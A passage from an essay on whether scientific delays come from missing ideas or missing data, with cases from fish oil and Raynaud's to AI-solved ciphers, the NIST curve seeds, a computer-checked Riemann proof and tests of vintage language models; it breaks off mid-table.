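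Freeman Dyson took up the same question in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, a 2012 essay in *Science*. He contrasted Thomas Kuhn and Peter Galison, both historians who had trained as physicists. Kuhn described scientific revolutions as changes of theory, while Galison wrote about the instruments of physics and the people who built them. In his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, Dyson had roughly counted seven revolutions driven by concepts in the previous 500 years, including those of Newton, Darwin and Einstein, and about 20 driven by tools.

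In Dyson's account, a revolution in concepts explains old things in new ways, while a revolution in tools discovers new things that need explaining. Many of the tool-driven discoveries therefore ended no delay, because no observation already on record needed explaining. The moons of Jupiter, for example, puzzled nobody before Galileo saw them. So Dyson's tally doesn't show that about three quarters of delays come from missing data. Among old puzzles, which the argument about superintelligence relies on, the share that needed only an idea may be much higher than the tally suggests.

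### More hypotheses than experiments

AI has made hypotheses much easier to produce, which gives some direct evidence of what becomes scarce next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

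*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter of all respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint. We would expect these results if missing ideas used to hold research back and missing data now does.

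This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The journalist Peter Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users of AI. They also described their own work from memory. And a backlog of untested hypotheses is easy to produce if the hypotheses are bad. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said that it didn't examine their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. About half the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so the backlog may contain few ideas as bold as continental drift.

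Scientists' requests to AI suggest the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, but once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining it.

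Better reasoning is still useful when there is a backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose that a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and that one in ten is true. It makes one discovery a month, whether 20 hypotheses are waiting or 2,000. A reasoner who could pick ten hypotheses of which three were true, partly by checking them against existing data, would triple the laboratory's discoveries without any extra experiments. However well the hypotheses are chosen, ten tests a month can't yield more than ten discoveries.

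The shortage of tests matters more in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Hall that mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but that testing a prediction about a protein requires making the protein and trying it in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, said that existing robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

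## Discoveries made later from records already on file

Researchers sometimes find something new in records that others filed years earlier. These finds are natural experiments on the causes of delay, because the records stayed the same while the method or the reader changed. But those are rarely the only changes. The later reader may also have a faster computer, or a hint from newer research about where to look.

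### Medical papers that nobody had read together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, based only on published papers. Raynaud's makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. Some papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have thick blood, and platelets (the cells that start clots) that clump too easily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins the blood, makes platelets less sticky, and helps vessels relax. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found nobody who had already suggested the treatment.

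He looked for chains in which A changes B and B contributes to C, so that A may affect C. In 1988 he used this method to connect magnesium with migraine, this time through 11 separate links. One was that magnesium hinders calcium from entering the muscle in blood vessel walls, as do some drugs doctors were already giving to prevent migraine.

Trials later gave both ideas modest support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. Among those with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack with cold in five of the 11 who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Other measurements also favored fish oil, but patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not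 benefit. No large trial seems to have followed.

Two German trials of magnesium for migraine in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, migraine attacks fell by 42% on magnesium and 16% on a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, about three in ten improved in each group. American neurologists rated magnesium "probably effective" in a 2012 guideline.

Swanson's cases are good evidence that connections can go unnoticed in print, but weaker evidence of long delays. Researchers measured fish oil's effect on the thickness of blood only in the early 1980s, so someone who had read everything could have made the connection perhaps five years before Swanson did. The physiologist Burton Altura had already suggested magnesium for migraine in a specialist journal in 1985.

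Many such chains may also lead nowhere. Suppose a disease involves 20 bodily changes and 100 different substances affect each one. That makes 2,000 possible treatments, and if ten of them work, 199 out of 200 are useless. Most of the skill is in choosing which chains to pursue, and Swanson picked two that looked promising.

AI systems now do this kind of reading. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse described Robin, a set of cooperating language models that searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed ripasudil, a drug that Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. People then tested it on cells in a dish and got encouraging results, but only a clinical trial can show whether it helps patients.

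### Old images and recordings

In 1998 the Hubble Space Telescope photographed HR 8799, a star about 130 light-years away. Nobody saw a planet in the images until 2009, when David Lafrenière and colleagues found one about 100,000 times fainter than the star.

A telescope spreads a star's light into a speckled halo, and a speckle looks much like a planet. But the halo is similar for every star the same camera photographs. Lafrenière's team divided the image into patches and calculated, for each patch, which mixture of images of other stars best reproduced the halo. Subtracting that mixture removed most of the speckles and left the planet. In 2011 Rémi Soummer and colleagues recovered two more planets from the same images.

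The method uses least-squares fitting, which has been in print since 1805, so astronomers in 1998 mainly lacked the idea of applying it this way. However, Lafrenière's team knew where to look, because Christian Marois and colleagues, several of them the same people, had announced all three planets in 2008 from new images taken in Hawaii. Anyone who cleaned up the Hubble images in 1998 would have found a faint dot that could equally have been a distant background star. They would have needed a later image to tell which it was. HR 8799 moves about 0.12 arcseconds a year across the sky, and a planet would move with it while a background star would stay behind. With better reasoning, astronomers could therefore have proposed the planet about ten years early and, with one more image, confirmed it perhaps nine years early.

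In 2019 Zachary Ross and colleagues found 1.81 million earthquakes in Southern California's archived continuous recordings from 2008 to 2017, about one every three minutes and roughly ten times as many as in the standard catalog. They searched the recordings for matches to the waves of about 284,000 known earthquakes. Earthquakes on the same part of a fault shake the ground in nearly the same pattern, so if a known pattern appears faintly at several stations, with the right delays between them, a small earthquake has probably happened near the known one.

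Seismologists already knew that these small earthquakes must exist, because Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter had shown in the 1940s that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Finding the individual events took an enormous amount of calculation, which Ross's team did on 200 graphics processors. Calculation is in principle a form of thought, so a mind that could calculate fast enough could have found them without waiting for the processors.

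Neural networks have since made such searches routine. In 2025 Manuel Florez, Bing Li and colleagues used one to find 86,276 earthquakes under the Yellowstone caldera in recordings from 2008 to 2022, again about ten times as many as had been found before. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency trained another on odd-looking objects and ran it on nearly 100 million small images cut from Hubble's archive. In two and a half days, the search found more than 1,300 strange objects, over 800 of which had not been described in the literature.

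Most of these finds are further examples of things scientists already understood, such as small earthquakes and colliding galaxies. They show that an archive can hold a lot that nobody has looked at, but they don't show that it holds a new law of nature. A few dozen of the Hubble objects fit no known class and may take years to explain.

### A chemical on the shelf

Magnesium diboride is a borderline case. Chemists had made it by 1953, and laboratories could later buy it from suppliers. In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu announced that his group in Japan had found that it superconducts, or carries current with no resistance, at temperatures up to 39 kelvin (−234 °C). The previous record for a simple metallic compound was 23 kelvin.

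The 48 years between 1953 and 2001 were not strictly a delay, because there was no puzzling observation to explain. The data were missing, since somebody had to cool a sample and measure it. But the measurement was cheap and had been possible all along. People had not thought to make it, just as they had not thought to measure the movements of pollen particles.

The best superconductors of the time contained metals such as niobium, and rules of thumb based on them gave researchers little reason to try magnesium. In 1957, Robinson Swift and David White measured the heat capacity of magnesium diboride over a temperature range that included its superconducting transition at 39 kelvin. A superconductor's heat capacity jumps at the transition, but the jump in magnesium diboride is small, and they reported no sign of superconductivity.

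A good theorist might have suggested the test. According to the theory of superconductivity that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Light atoms vibrate faster, which can raise the temperature at which the pairs form, and boron is very light. That clue falls short of a prediction, and it looks much stronger in hindsight. By the 1990s, though, physicists could calculate such effects for real crystals, and Jens Kortus and colleagues used such calculations to explain the result within weeks of Akimitsu's announcement.

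Even a rough ranking of the compounds would have been valuable. If testing a compound takes a day, a laboratory working 250 days a year needs 40 years to test 10,000 compounds. Testing only the 100 most promising would take about five months.

### Old ciphers

From mid-September 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). One was an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, deciphered it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. His best copy was a blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), and the model both transcribed the symbols and broke the code.

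The most useful evidence here is Satoshi Tomokiyo's online list of unsolved historical ciphers. Tomokiyo told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them in about a month. Unlike a collection of famous delays, his list dates from before anyone knew which ciphers could be solved. So, at least for this kind of record, a better or more persistent reader could solve most of what had defeated human readers.

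In 1949, Claude Shannon published a way to calculate how much text a codebreaker needs. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the letters, so identifying the right one, the key, takes 88 bits of information. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1.5. The other 3.2 bits are evidence about the key, because a wrong key produces gibberish. So 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters, are normally enough to determine the key. Solving a code with 500 numbers, each standing for a word or a syllable, takes a text several hundred numbers long.

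*Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve a two-line numerical cipher attributed to a book of 1653, but a reader soon posted a link to a claimed refutation. A text this short may have several sensible readings, so a plausible one is weaker evidence that the solution is correct than it would be for a long letter.

Germany's wartime Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, or 67 bits, so about 21 letters of an encrypted German message are enough to determine the setting. But trying every setting at a billion a second would take 5,000 years. *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (Sciortino, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg employee with no codebreaking experience used GPT-6 Astra to read a 1941 Enigma message in ten hours. Jim Gillogly had published a shortcut for such messages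 in 1995, which finds the rotor positions first and then the plugboard wiring. The message may therefore have stayed secret mainly because few people had the skill and time to work on it.

Many of the ciphers probably went unsolved because they received little expert attention. A few hobbyists and scholars shared a large number of them, and some may have had only a few evenings of serious work in 200 years. If so, AI's sudden success is better evidence of how scarce that attention was than of the limits of human intelligence.

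### The elliptic-curve seeds

The seeds of the US elliptic curves are a better test, because experts cared about them and had offered a reward. Elliptic curves are equations that computers use to sign messages and set up secure connections. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of recommended curves. Each one came from a "seed", an arbitrary-looking 160-bit number that a standard procedure scrambles to produce part of the equation. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

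The best lead was a recollection by Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that he believed the seeds came from scrambling a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs tried to guess the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased Claude model where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke sentence supposedly used to make the seeds, and that the model had the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48 rather than a sentence. drand48 is an ordinary random number generator that many computers include, and it was started with the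 time on the clock.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The program reads the time in seconds, produces one candidate seed after another and keeps those that give a valid curve. For P-256, one of the curves, the clock showed 01:52:34 on August 16, 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd candidate.

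A match like this can hardly be luck. The years 1997 and 1998 contain 63 million seconds. If the program tries 7,000 candidates for each second, about the most that any of the published curves required, it produces roughly 4 × 10¹¹ seeds, or 2³⁹, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. An unrelated seed has a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of appearing in that list, so a single match provides 121 bits of evidence.

Nobody needed AI or a modern computer to find it. The search takes about 9 × 10¹² steps of the generator, and a home computer of 2000 running 50 million steps a second would have finished in two days. The discovery was delayed 26 years, from 2000 to 2026, though it was possible for nearly all of that time. Solinas's recorded recollection, which was honest but mistaken, made things worse by sending people looking for sentences.

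The story of the joke sentence had been on the web for years and was probably in the model's training data, so the model may have succeeded by trying something else despite exposure to the false lead. The explanation of the seeds is not quite complete. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda and the Anthropic team could not work out why the agency skipped the others.

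### Mathematics

In mathematics, delays in discovery always reflect missing ideas, because a proof requires no observations. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which is still unproved.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. There are 455,052,511 primes up to 10 billion, and the formula gives about 3,100 more. If the hypothesis is true, the error for large x is always less than √x × ln x ÷ (8π), which is about 92,000 for x = 10 billion. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, an infinite sum closely tied to the primes. He suggested that all the zeros of the function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had checked ten trillion zeros by computer,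 and every one was on the line. This didn't prove the hypothesis, because an unchecked zero could still lie off the line, though in most sciences such evidence would have settled the matter.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records further checks at the University of Waterloo and a rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues that appeared five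 days later. The rewrite is about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original.

Many people had expected a proof to need a deep new insight. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October Tao thought the problem was still beyond AI and suggested that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof used no new type of mathematics, so Tao's second possibility, a new connection between areas, was closer.

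Zador, a neuroscientist, used an automated method to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician. If his sorting is roughly right, the proof resembles Swanson's work with medical papers, on a much larger scale.

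The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in 2026 came 167 years after Riemann posed the problem in 1859. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument relies on tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, which mathematicians developed mostly in the twentieth century. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The delay therefore does not mean that Riemann's contemporaries were slow, since no human mathematician could feasibly have found this proof until recently. A much better reasoner could in principle have worked out those tools for itself and found the proof at any time after 1859, though nobody knows how much thinking that would have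 taken.

The proof was also partly a human achievement. Torres notes that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a related result. In other cases people did less. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked the model for working during the World Cup final.

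A method can also be published without anyone knowing how good it is. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map, given the cost of each possible cable. Otakar Borůvka solved it in 1926 for the power grid of Moravia, and people have looked for faster methods ever since. The ideal is a linear-time method, where doubling the number of possible cables only doubles the work. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved this in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices.

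In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees that makes no random choices and uses edge weights only by comparing them. They proved that it was as fast as any other algorithm of that kind, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If any such algorithm runs in linear time, theirs does too, so a linear-time algorithm may already have been published.

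### Checking an answer without new data

| Find | On record | Found | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | Early 1980s | 1986 | A small trial, partly |
| Planet of HR 8799 | 1998 | 2009 | Newer images of the same planet |
| Small Californian earthquakes | 2008 to 2017 | 2019 | Matching signals at several stations |
| Superconducting magnesium diboride | 1953 (the compound) | 2001 | A new measurement |
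| Letter to Marmont | 1809 | 2026 | Readable text |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | 2000 | 2026 | An exact match |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026 | A computer-checked proof |

The last three rows are AI's clearest successes with old problems, and in each case anyone can check the answer at a desk. Schneier observes that AI is good at work that involves a lot of searching and testing. Yudkowsky made a similar point after the Riemann proof, saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

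A machine that can test its own guesses can make many bad ones without harm, but natural science often lacks a strict enough test. If a machine tries a million wrong hypotheses against a record, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of fitting by luck, about 1,000 of them will fit. A 20-bit test, which a wrong hypothesis passes about once in a million tries, would cut that to about one. The seeds provided 121 bits, so a wrong answer had almost no chance of fitting. Mercury's extra advance provided only about three, so more guesses would mostly have produced more wrong theories that fit.

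Some scientific records are much stricter tests of a theory. The *Eltanin*'s magnetic profile, for example, gave about 19 bits of evidence. A researcher can also hold back part of a record to test theories on, as Yudkowsky's fictional scientists did with their students. This works on any archive large enough to divide, and earthquake catalogs, sky surveys and collections of genomes are good candidates.

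Dividing a record doesn't help if nobody recorded the crucial fact. Even many more papers on fish oil and blood could not have shown how many patients would stop having attacks. A better reader of medical papers would mostly have produced a better list of trials to run, but many scientists in the 2026 survey already had more hypotheses than they could test.

The ciphers, the seeds and the proofs have one advantage as evidence about machines, because the models can't have memorized answers that nobody knew. But the models had been trained on almost everything people had written by 2026, so their success doesn't show what a machine could have found with only the knowledge of 1859 or 1998. Researchers have begun to study that question with vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date.

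## Tests with AI held to past knowledge or given only measurements

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach Einstein's 1915 theory of general relativity by itself. The system couldn't have memorized the theory, so its success would show directly that the knowledge available by 1911 was enough to reach it.

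### The Einstein test

The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier. Every ingredient of general relativity was in print by 1908, and by 1911 Einstein had also published a prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model trained on his papers would start from where he stood four years before he finished. If it passed, it would have matched one human physicist, which would be little evidence of how much earlier a better reasoner could have found the theory. To measure that, experimenters would have to move the cutoff back until the model failed. The history of the ingredients suggests that a much better reasoner could have proposed the theory in 1865 and had good grounds for it by 1888. A success with an 1888 cutoff would support that estimate.

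In May 2026, five researchers from Canada, Denmark, Israel and the United States published a fuller protocol under the name "Einstein Test":

1. The developers submit the design of their system and the way they train it.
2. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and assembles everything known before it, leaving out whatever came later.
3. The testers describe the problem as scientists of the time saw it, trying not to hint at which facts turned out to matter.
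4. The system may ask for experiments. A team of experts supplies the results of any experiment that was possible at the time, and carries it out if necessary.
5. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. To pass, it must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

Because step 4 allows new data, a success would not necessarily show that the existing records were sufficient. For example, with a cutoff of 1829, a system that asked for a particle's position every 30 seconds might well explain Brownian motion, although nobody had recorded such positions. This would show that the instruments of 1829 could supply the necessary data, but not that the existing literature contained it. Testers could distinguish the two by running the protocol once with step 4 and once without it. If the system passed only with experiments, then data had been missing.

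The experts in step 4 also know the answer, and they could give it away without meaning to. For example, they might provide a better table when asked about Mercury than when asked about Venus.

### Models trained on old text

Nobody seems to have run the full protocol, but several groups have built vintage language models, three of which are most relevant here. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

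| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to Hassabis's experiment. He gave Machina Mirabilis four physics problems whose solutions led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers sounded like old physics without making sense.

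Hla's prompts also helped a lot by listing the assumptions of classical physics and asking which one had failed. If a prompt listed eight assumptions, picking the right one would take three bits of information. If physicists of the time took 1,000 things for granted, finding the faulty one without a list would take about ten bits, so the prompt would have supplied about seven of them. For gravity, Hla also described the person in a closed elevator, the thought experiment Einstein used to explain his equivalence principle.

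A description of the problem can contain an unintended hint. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which uses Max Planck's quantum hypothesis as its test case, gives the textbook account, in which classical physics predicted in 1900 that a hot body would give off infinite energy at high frequencies, and Planck responded by proposing that energy comes in fixed amounts. But physicists began to call this problem the "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911, and Planck was responding in October 1900 to new infrared measurements that did not fit the formula he had been defending. A prompt based on the textbook account would include the claim that classical physics had failed, which Planck did not yet believe, and omit the new data he needed.

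In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, their language model whose training text stops in 1930. They measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and averaged the scores by decade. Surprise is measured in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of text. A model that gives each character a 50% chance before seeing it scores one bit per byte, and a lower score means the text was easier to predict. Talkie's surprise rose after its cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

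Talkie's best performance on something new was in programming. Given a few example programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few very simple ones. In one case the prompt included a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, a small step that it can't have taken from memory.

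Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured surprise in the same way for TypewriterLM and other vintage models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The vintage models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat.

These curves are weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than they look. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese on histories that narrate events year by year. The text becomes gradually harder for the model to predict, starting before 1840. The court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820, because officials did not compile the next set until 1856. A similar rise in difficulty appeared in a model whose training text included the test passages, so something other than the cutoff must cause part of the rise.

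The gradual rise matters for the Einstein test too, because people take years to write about recent events. A collection of texts that ends in 1911 has thousands of books on Newton's gravity and very little on the spacetime that Minkowski introduced in 1908. The existing models are also trained almost entirely on English text, while Einstein published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita set out tensor calculus in French. An English-only model would have to reinvent much of what Einstein could look up.

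### Leakage

Leakage is knowledge from after the cutoff that gets into a model's training or testing. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws, but got several of the dates wrong. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Later text is hard to keep out of the training data because libraries misdate some books, and later editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalog numbers, donors' notes and web addresses from their books before training. They mention another vintage model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

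Even a very small amount of later text in the training data could spoil these tests. If one token in a million of Talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 260,000 tokens, or about two books. A single encyclopedia article on relativity would spoil the test for a model with a 1900 cutoff.

Nearly all text from before 1930 exists only on paper, and the usual programs for reading scanned pages make many mistakes. Newer AI programs make fewer, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that they can insert modern facts into the old text. Talkie's developers therefore used the older kind. They suspect that bad scans are one reason Talkie does worse than a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and they are building their own scanner. The damage is probably worst for physics, since ordinary text recognition tends to garble equations.

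A model can also pick up modern ideas when developers train it to hold a conversation, because the training answers are usually written or graded by a modern AI. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed an answer only if its words came from a passage printed before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This is the strictest method so far, though a modern AI wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked.

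*Time Machine Experiments* reports that the far easier approach of telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 does not work reliably. The model may avoid naming a later discovery but still use what followed from it.

### Why a small model's failure says little

Luo and colleagues also tested several models on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Guessing gets about 25% right.

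| Model | Cutoff | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, Hla's model did no better than guessing. The test is a little unfair, because some questions assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own set of tests, the gap between Talkie and its modern counterpart shrank by about half. Still, a model that struggles with school science would not derive general relativity from any collection of texts, so the failure of these models is almost no evidence about what the texts of the time contained.

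Suppose a model of this size would find general relativity in 1% of attempts if the records of the time were sufficient, and never if they weren't. A failure would then provide only 0.014 bits of evidence that the records were insufficient, and it would take about 70 independent failures to provide one bit. A success would be much stronger evidence that they were sufficient, but only if leaks of later knowledge were very rare. If leaks alone produced the right answer in 5% of attempts, a success would provide about a quarter of a bit.

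Questioning these models in conversation may understate their abilities. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie ranked first among the models that could be scored by the probability they gave to real answers from the period. But its accuracy on questions of knowledge and inference fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after its developers trained it to converse. When models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones could not compete with commercial models.

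In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger vintage model, at the level of GPT-3 (2020), that summer. In September, though, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed Talkie among the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would be a large improvement, but leading models are trained on many times as much text, and most of the remaining text from before 1931 is lost or has not been digitized.

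### Discoveries in disguise

A researcher can avoid the shortage of old text by giving a modern model a famous problem with the names removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test on a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. For each pair of rival explanations, the model had to pick the one that reinterprets the accepted picture, making the same predictions more simply. Three of the pairs came from the history of science and two were made up. One condition used the real names, and the others used arbitrary labels, with or without figures for how well each explanation fitted the data.

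| Pair of explanations | Real names | Labels, with figures | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever the symbols around it are called. The model was probably relying on memorized history rather than evaluating the explanations.

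The results on the made-up pairs don't fit that reading very well. No history book describes these pairs, yet accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25%, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps meaningful names help a model reason, as they help people, or the labels misled it. The percentages come from 12 repeats of only five questions, and the model was small for 2026. The test is good evidence that success on a famous case proves little, but weaker evidence that models can't judge unfamiliar ones.

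In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues ask models to produce the solution instead of choosing it. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. This makes recall harder, but whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution and has to decide which facts to include, and that decision may have been the hardest part of the original discovery.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also describes an experiment in which the data could easily confirm the right idea, but a language model never proposed it. The model had to suggest the missing part of a formula, which was a wave, sin 3x. Its suggestions included sin πx, sin 2πx and sin 3.7x, and a separate program checked them against the data. When the researchers gave that program the right answer, sin 3x accounted for 97% of what the formula had left unexplained, while the near miss sin 2.9x accounted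 for 68%.

### Guessing the next paper

In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can combine two earlier papers into the main idea of a later one. They collected about 17,000 examples from eight fields, including physics, mathematics and economics. The model reads summaries of the two earlier papers and writes an idea, which another AI grades from 1 to 10 for similarity to the later paper's main idea. In a check on 60 ideas, the grades agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students.

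A small open model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 4.75, which usually means it had the right topic but missed the main contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model on the task, rewarding it for ideas close to the real ones, and it scored 34% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. They trained it only on papers about language and computing, but it also improved in the other fields.

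This suggests that some of the skill of combining ideas can be learned. But an AI that had read the later paper chose the two earlier papers for the model. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, so picking out one pair takes up to 39 bits of information, which the model was given. Don Swanson had to find the two literatures himself before he could connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

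The later papers in the test date from after July 2023, but the models' earlier training may have included some of them, which would inflate the scores. The grading can also understate the models' ability, because a model that found a different and better idea in the same two papers would get a low score.

### From measurements to laws

Programs that look for laws in tables of numbers are much older than language models. The best known are the BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s. One of them rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. If two quantities rose together, the program tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them.

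| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
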